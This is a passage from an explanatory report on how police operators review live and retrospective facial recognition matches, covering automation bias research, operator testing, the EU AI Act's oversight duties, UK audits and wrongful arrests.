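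The wording on the screen also matters. Malamas and Koutras report that people, including some who had been sceptical, accepted a tool's recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive. Simply changing "Match found" to "Possible match" might therefore make an operator stricter. But that too would change the criterion, and there is no reason to expect it to make operators more alike.

### Four warnings instead of two

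A yes-or-no alert doesn't show how sure the software is. Grading alerts by certainty should let operators focus on the doubtful ones. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested this in a simulated metro checkpoint in Beijing. Students had nine seconds to decide whether an X-rayed bag contained a knife, a gun, scissors or a cutter. 30% of the bags did. In one condition, the software labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe". In another, it could also answer "Warning" or "Possible safe" when less certain. The software was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

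Students' performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of alert when they used the less accurate software. With the 90% accurate software, they did worse with the graded alerts, averaging a d′ of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone. They beat the software by about 11% when they used the yes-or-no alerts.

This result is odd because the graded alerts contained all the information in the simple ones. A student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have received the same advice. Zhou suggests that the extra categories caused confusion and stress. The categories may also have encouraged students to overrule the software on the doubtful bags, where it was still usually right.

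Chance could also explain the drop. Only 18 students provided usable data, six for each level of accuracy, so one or two confused people could have produced it. Zhou recruited 21 and explains only one of the three exclusions: that person's accuracy fell below the software's. Excluding someone for that reason also overstates how much people improve on the software.

As we would expect, students given yes-or-no alerts improved less on the software's d′ when the software was more accurate. The improvement was about 70% when the software was right 70% of the time, 41% at 80% and 11% at 90%. Zhou concludes that graded alerts suit weaker systems and simple alerts suit accurate ones, which would favour simple alerts for today's facial recognition. Each group had only six people, so this is little more than a hypothesis worth testing. The groups were also too small to show whether either format made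 people more alike.

### Breaks

European rules require airport screeners to stop looking at X-ray images after about 20 minutes and to do something else for at least 10. At many checkpoints, screeners rotate between the screen and other jobs, such as searching bags.

The evidence for the rule is mixed, although the rule seems sensible given Mackworth's findings on long watches. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) cites a study of airport checkpoints in which performance fell after ten minutes when screeners were busy. In a simulated task, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had one group work for an hour without a break while another rested for ten minutes after every 20. Performance didn't decline in either group, and the breaks reduced distress but made no difference to errors.

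Average performance can stay flat while some operators get worse quickly and others improve, which would be a reason to let operators decide for themselves when to stop. In a trial reported in CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, staff screened bags remotely for up to an hour, and 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if they could stop early when their concentration slipped. Of the remedies here, this one most directly addresses differences between people. However, it relies on operators noticing their own fatigue, and the sonar operators who worked through the night grew more confident in their mistakes.

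In a police van, the long waits between alerts may harm an operator's attention more than the hours of looking at a screen. Rotating the operator with an officer on the street would at least break up the boredom and would let operators see for themselves how their decisions turned out.

### A headset that tracks the eyes

Software might catch lapses in attention that operators don't notice in themselves. Marois and colleagues developed Scantracker, which runs on a mixed-reality headset that tracks the operator's gaze. It flashes yellow chevrons around a camera feed the operator has neglected, gradually draws an orange bar around one they have watched for too long, and shows a small picture of a clipboard and a cup of coffee to suggest a ten-second rest when their eye movements indicate fading vigilance.

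Marois and colleagues tried a headset in the operations centre of Quebec City's airport, where staff watch a wall of 60 camera feeds while answering calls and writing reports. Four operators wore it for 13 sessions of about an hour, and six others worked 12 sessions without it.

The airport study could not establish whether Scantracker helped operators detect more incidents, because security restrictions prevented the researchers from interfering with live surveillance and they had no objective measure of detection. In an earlier laboratory test, people searched the screens more efficiently with Scantracker but did not detect more incidents. At the airport, workload was about the same with and without it. Operators without the headset rated their own performance higher, at 9.4 out of 10 compared with 6.2, although the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. Marois and colleagues suggest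 that the notices made operators more aware of what they had been missing.

Operators rated the usefulness of notices about neglected cameras at 4.0 out of 10, those about vigilance at 3.6 and those about staring too long at 2.3. Laboratory participants had rated them 7.0, 5.0 and 5.5. One operator said the notices were a good reminder to look up from other work, but another couldn't concentrate on that work while waiting for the next notice. Operators also complained about the headset's weight, its tinted visor, and a menu that popped up whenever they looked down at the keyboard. One of the four operators contributed five of the 13 sessions, so the averages depend heavily on that person's opinion.

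Marois and colleagues conclude that Scantracker can offer useful assistance, but these ratings don't support a conclusion that strong. The idea might still narrow the gap between operators, because those who neglect some cameras would get more notices than those who already scan them all. One participant thought it would suit colleagues who lacked "the reflex of looking at the cameras". For live facial recognition, a simpler version could check whether the operator had looked at both photographs before accepting a match. It could detect an operator like C in the earlier example, who accepts half the alerts without looking, but it couldn't show whether an operator who looked had compared the faces.

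### A programme for comparing operators

An organisation could find out at modest cost which of these remedies its own operators need by testing the operators off duty and comparing the results with how they handle a few test alerts on duty.

To collect the test pairs, the organisation would first run its own software on photographs of people who had consented, and keep 100 pairs of different people that scored above its threshold. These would be as hard to tell apart as the pairs in real false alerts, whereas pairs made by hand would probably be too easy. It would then add 100 pairs showing the same person, using old photographs and ordinary camera images.

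Every operator would then judge the same 200 pairs on the screen they use at work. At ten seconds a pair, this takes 33 minutes, or two sittings of 17. Since everyone sees the same pairs, the organisation can compare operators' d′ and c fairly, and could also compare them with those of another force. If operators' true values of F, the share of false alerts they accept, average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the scores for F would have a reliability of about 0.9. Comparisons between two operators would be less precise, and their scores would need to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

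A test in a quiet room, where half the pairs are false, won't show which operators stop checking on a dull afternoon. To find out, the organisation would plant a lookalike in about one deployment in ten, which is rare enough to leave the operators' habits mostly unchanged. In a force with London's 203 deployments a year, this gives only 40 test alerts in two years, too few to score individuals, but the results can be pooled. If the operators together accepted 35% of the lookalikes in the test room and 60% in the van, the difference would be about three times its standard error. The organisation would then know that its operators could tell the faces apart but weren't using that ability at work, and more practice with faces would not solve that problem.

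Different results call for different responses:

- An operator with a low d′ in the test room needs training in comparing faces, or a different job.
- One with a good d′ but an extreme c needs to know what standard the organisation expects. The organisation must first decide how many lost matches a wrongful stop is worth.
- If the whole team does worse on duty, the organisation should look at what else people are doing when alerts arrive, and how long they wait for one.

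Managers should retest anyone with a very low score before acting on it, because the worst result in any group is partly bad luck. They should also exclude test alerts from the published figures, because each one would otherwise count as a software error.

The same tests can show whether a remedy works. Half the operators, chosen at random, would take a new course first, and everyone would sit the test again before the other half took it. To learn whether the course had made people more alike, the organisation would compare the spread of scores as well as the average, after removing the part that comes from luck:

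true variance of F = observed variance − average of F(1 − F) / n

where n is the number of lookalikes each person judged. Small teams limit what this can reveal. With 20 operators, the estimate of the spread has a standard error of about 16% of its value. A course that halved the differences between operators would probably show up. The 5 to 15% reduction that might come from hiring by test score would not.

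## What do the rules ask of reviewers, and are they followed?

A police force has little reason to run tests that might show its operators accepting most false alerts, unless someone requires it to. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates duties concerning the people who review the output of automated systems. It doesn't bind British police, who follow national guidance, data protection law and court rulings.

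### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, usually without their involvement). Companies that supply such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any result, so a facial recognition operator must be able to reject an alert, however high its score.

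Suppliers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. During the Act's drafting, the European Parliament warned, citing experiments, that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final text offers little explanation.

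Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, which in policing would be the force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in amendments agreed that year EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Since February 2025, another part of the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. A watchlist of 17,000 people, like London's, would be hard to fit within those exceptions.

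### Two people instead of one

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's preamble says that one of them can be the operator, and that recording both checks in the system's log may be enough.

The two-person rule has a large exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself, but a country could pass a law exempting all its police. The rule would then mostly affect other users, such as casinos that watch for banned gamblers, where that is legal.

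Adding a second reviewer can lower or raise the share of false alerts that get through, depending on whether both reviewers must accept an alert or only one. In the earlier example, the lenient operator A accepts 80% of false alerts and the stricter operator B accepts 35.6%, though they are equally good at telling true alerts from false ones. Suppose they judge independently. If both must accept, the share of false alerts that get through is 0.80 × 0.356, or 28%. If one acceptance is enough, a false alert is stopped only when both reject it, so the share is 1 − (0.20 × 0.644), or 87%.

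| Who reviews | False alerts accepted (of 100) | True alerts accepted (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 882 |
| B alone | 36 | 720 |
| A and B, both must accept | 28 | 706 |
| A and B, either can accept | 87 | 896 |
| Two operators like A, both must accept | 64 | 864 |
| Two operators like B, both must accept | 13 | 576 |

Article 14 requires both people to accept an alert. The London trial teams instead intervened whenever their members disagreed. Reviewer B alone would have caught most of the false alerts that reviewers A and B catch together. Adding A catches about seven more false alerts but also rejects 14 more true ones, which is worthwhile if a wrongful stop is more than twice as bad as a lost match.

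The rule can also make the result depend more on who is on duty. If the system wrongly flagged an innocent person, two operators like A would have a 64% chance of both accepting the match, while two like B would have a 13% chance. That gap of 51 percentage points is wider than the 44-point gap between A and B working alone. A force could avoid this by always pairing a lenient operator with a strict one, but it would first have to find out which operators are lenient and which are strict.

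All of this assumes that the two operators' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely when they are looking at the same pictures. If A and B always saw the same degree of likeness between two faces, A, who needs less convincing, would accept every alert that B accepts. The pair would then accept 36 false alerts and 720 true ones, the same as B alone. Two operators like A would accept 80 false alerts instead of 64. Real pairs probably fall between unrelated mistakes and identical ones, because an old photograph or a shadow across the jaw misleads both people, while a moment's inattention usually affects only one.

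Both operators also know that the software has found a match, and may see its score and the alleged offence. If the second operator knows what the first decided, that is another shared cue, probably a strong one, since Howard's volunteers gave a person's verdict about as much weight as a computer's. A court might decide that "separately" rules this out, but a log with two approvals can't show whether the second operator knew the first one's decision.

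Operators could instead decide at the same moment on separate screens. This would also save time while the person walks away.

Lawmakers who wanted to exempt the police from the rule could cite London's figures. If A and B reviewed the 2,077 alerts from 2024–25, they would together reject about seven of the ten false ones, but also about 450 true ones. More skilled operators would reject far fewer true alerts, so whether the rule is disproportionate depends partly on who reviews them.

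### Awareness as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty concerning automation bias will work as written, partly because it falls on the supplier. The supplier controls the screen design and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls how tired reviewers are, how much other work they have, whether anyone holds them to account, and whether their supervisors expect every alert to lead to a stop. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read it together with the article that sets out the supplier's duty, so that organisations using the system would have to deal with the causes they control.

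Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat their Article 14 duty as just a duty to warn people about automation bias. A paragraph in the manual would probably achieve little, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that telling people to be careful doesn't prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want courts to interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce it, and they want the technical standards being written for the Act to refer to current research.

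A supplier anxious to comply might make reviewers too strict. If warnings made operators stricter but no better at comparing faces, they would turn someone like A into someone like B. More true alerts would be lost, and the supplier wouldn't bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep power over decisions. The choice is defensible, but nobody has presented it to the public in those terms.

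Enforcement would also be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. An operator can accept a lookalike after an honest comparison. Proof normally takes an experiment with many decisions. Suppose an operator accepts 36% of false matches when judging alone and 43% when software has recommended them, a shift of the size the word-puzzle experiment suggested. The operator would have to judge about 370 false matches in each condition before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

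For this reason, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps would expose an inattentive operator like C but would reveal much less about one who studies every pair of faces and believes the software anyway.

The experts would also need to know which decisions were wrong, which can be hard to establish. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which a supplier promises that its hiring system will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. A reviewer could see the shortfall and still judge the process fair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. A face match, by contrast, is either correct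 or incorrect, but the police seldom learn which when an operator rejects the alert.

### What British police must do

National guidance from the College of Policing leaves the decision on each alert to an officer. The Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025, limits when the police can let software alone make a decision that seriously affects someone. It treats a decision as automated unless a person is meaningfully involved, and an operator who accepted every alert without looking would be unlikely to meet that test. But the Act sets no minimum viewing time or standard of accuracy for reviewers, so a force can comply without knowing what share of false alerts its operators reject.

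In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The force had relied partly on an officer's review of every match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept this review as a substitute for testing the software, and noted that people also make mistakes in identification.

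The High Court was more favourable to the police in the case Shaun Thompson helped to bring. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law and contained effective safeguards. The court ruled on the policy, and a sound policy doesn't guarantee that operators are good at rejecting false alerts.

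### The regulator's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and has been auditing how police forces use facial recognition. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes research on what the public wants from regulation. People most often named accuracy (53%), followed by proper training for officers (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%).

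A 2025 audit of UK police facial recognition reported favourably on human review. Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* quotes the regulator's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, as saying that the forces had made sure trained staff provided oversight "to mitigate the risk of discrimination". The auditors looked at training, the retention of personal information and the forces' assessments of data protection risks, and did not focus on the technology. They could establish that trained people were reviewing matches, but finding out whether those people reduced discrimination would require comparing their decisions about different groups.

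The regulator was also slow to publish the details. Computer Weekly noted that the summary of the 2025 audit did not specify the auditors' recommendations. The regulator said it would include findings relevant to other forces in a report due in spring 2026, but the report did not appear until 18 August.

That report was more critical. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* says the regulator made 107 recommendations to the five forces it had audited, an average of about 21 each, and described compliance as "inconsistent overall". The regulator called for clearer senior oversight, better training, and staff who understood their roles and responsibilities. The forces accepted all of the recommendations at least in part. Some concerned good practice rather than breaches of the law, so the total overstates how often the forces broke the rules.

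Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that live facial recognition did better in the audits than searches made after a crime. Keaney was still concerned that a growing number of forces were adopting the live version with no experience of using it in public places. Their operators would start with little idea of how often the software is wrong or what its mistakes look like.

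Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition over a possible software fault rather than leaving operators to deal with it. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the force had found signs of potential bias. It worked with the supplier, commissioned a further academic assessment and revised its procedures before deciding to resume. The regulator's audit rated the force's live use "reasonable", the second-highest of four ratings.

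### The framework proposed in November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the UK government announced that it would replace the current mix of rules with a single legal framework. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the main proposals, which followed a ten-week public consultation. A new independent body would replace the existing oversight roles and have added powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The framework would cover other public bodies as well as the police.

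According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the new body could, in extreme cases, ask a court to ban a force from using the technology. A statutory code of practice would set rules for every force, and businesses such as shops would have a separate code. The law would also require independent tests of the technology for bias by age, gender or race.

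The announcement describes no equivalent test for the officers who review the alerts. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, who supports live facial recognition on the basis of proper legal safeguards and "a real police officer making the final decision". If that officer is one of the safeguards, it seems odd to test only the software. The code of practice could still require forces to test their operators in the way the previous section described.

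William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises on police use of these technologies, welcomed the plans but found them short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what the promise of "meaningful oversight" will mean in practice and whether the new body will have enough money. He also reports that the deployments he has recently watched differed from force to force. He doesn't describe the differences, so they may not have involved how operators judged alerts, but they suggest that national guidance has not made practice uniform.

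### Searches made after a crime

Retrospective searches provide more evidence on whether people follow the rules, but the task differs from judging a live alert. The reviewer usually chooses from a list of candidates, doesn't have to decide in seconds, and can look for other evidence before anyone approaches the suspect. Mistakes can be much more serious, since they may lead to an arrest at home and hours in a cell. Failure rates from these searches therefore can't be applied to operators in a police van, but they do show whether reviewers carry out checks when they have time.

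The New York Police Department has stricter rules for these searches than the two-person rule in Article 14. Once an analyst has found a match, a second member of the team must look at it and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to detectives. On 17 November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation published a report on how the police follow their policy. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the report found that the police largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but had gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping.

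One gap was in the supervisor's approval. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), relaying a trade publication's account of the findings, reports that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches lacked it. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, so it has an interest in the subject. Its figure of 8,700 unchecked searches looks wrong because it is a third of the roughly 26,000 searches that a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, made in 2025. The proportion may still be right.

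Skipping the supervisor's approval can undo much of its benefit, although a match that lacks approval may still be correct, and the supervisor might have approved it anyway. Suppose, as an illustration, that the analyst is as lenient as operator A, the supervisor is as strict as B, and they judge independently. Then 28 of 100 false matches get through if the supervisor sees every match, and 46 get through if a third bypass the supervisor.

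The Department of Investigation's report includes a letter about Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after a facial recognition search in a public lewdness case. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he told CBS New York that the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody. Prosecutors continued the case after his lawyers offered evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene, but later dropped it. The Legal Aid Society, which represented him, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years.

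A supervisor comparing two faces might well have approved the match with Williams, because a picture of a face gives little idea of height. Any detective who compared the description with the man would have seen the difference in height. In a case like this, a second person with different evidence is more useful than another person looking at the same photographs.

British police divide the work in a similar way. The software searches a national database that holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. A trained operator checks the candidates the software returns, then passes any match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to weigh it against the other evidence.

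His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, reported on these searches on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes its finding that some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others acted on a possible match without enough corroboration. Inspectors also found that some users had uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces, which made a reliable match less likely.

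Only some of these failings look like automation bias. An investigator who has never learned that a match is just a lead may be following the rules as he understands them, and a short course could correct the misunderstanding. Automation bias seems a more likely explanation when an investigator knows the rule but still doesn't look for other evidence. The published accounts give no figure for how common either failing was, beyond the small number of inappropriate actions mentioned earlier.

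Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of south Asian heritage, who reportedly looked ten years younger. Police held Choudhury for nearly ten hours, and he is claiming damages. If they followed the usual procedure, an operator and an investigator had both considered the match before the arrest.

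### Do oversight rules excuse bad software?

The British government knew from tests that the software behind these searches was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly match black and Asian people than white people. The official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* includes a statement that the police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from this bias. The government asked the inspectorate to examine the matter, and the inspectors found that some users did not follow those practices.

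The APCC, which represents England and Wales's police and crime commissioners, drew a harsher conclusion from the same tests. It said the police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. There was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in a particular case, but the commissioners attributed this more to luck than to design.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, had warned about this kind of reasoning in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from its advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

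Green also thinks that promising human oversight can make a faulty or controversial tool seem safe, which allows a government to adopt it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to notice. He would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

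Oversight rules can make a bad tool easier to defend without preventing anyone from replacing it. The biased search software fits Green's account well, since officials cited human practices as protection against a known fault. But they did not use human review as a reason to keep the software permanently. The government commissioned the tests that exposed the bias, and it says a more accurate algorithm without that bias will be available to forces from 2027. Suspected bias also led police in Essex to stop and change their system.

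Green's claim about what people can do is also open to challenge, because the Allegheny County call workers and the tired sonar operators both caught some of their software's mistakes. Defenders of human review can fairly reply that it doesn't have to catch every mistake to be worth having. This is a weaker defence of a particular police force, because success in child protection or sonar doesn't show that the force's operators can tell lookalikes apart.

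Johann Laux, one of the two critics of the AI Act's wording, defends human oversight in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) while accepting that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He compares them to elected officials, whom democracies give power but also place checks on because they might misuse it. He proposes designing oversight the same way, by assuming that reviewers will sometimes fail and limiting the damage when they do.

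The police inspectorate draws a similar conclusion from its own findings. Kathryn Stone, the inspector who spoke about the report, wants forces to be able to show that "decisions are still subject to human judgment". She also calls for clearer law, stronger national standards and better governance. Pete Fussey, who observed the London trial, told the Guardian that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet inspectors had found investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. Neither Stone nor Fussey treats these failures as a reason to take people out of the process.

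Green would not necessarily remove human reviewers either, since he allows for human oversight where evidence supports it. He and its defenders disagree largely about whether that evidence must come before the police start using a system. Britain has taken some steps towards the public review he wants, with a consultation and a planned Police Reform Bill that Parliament can debate. But forces are already using live facial recognition, and the government has paid to triple the number of vans that carry it.
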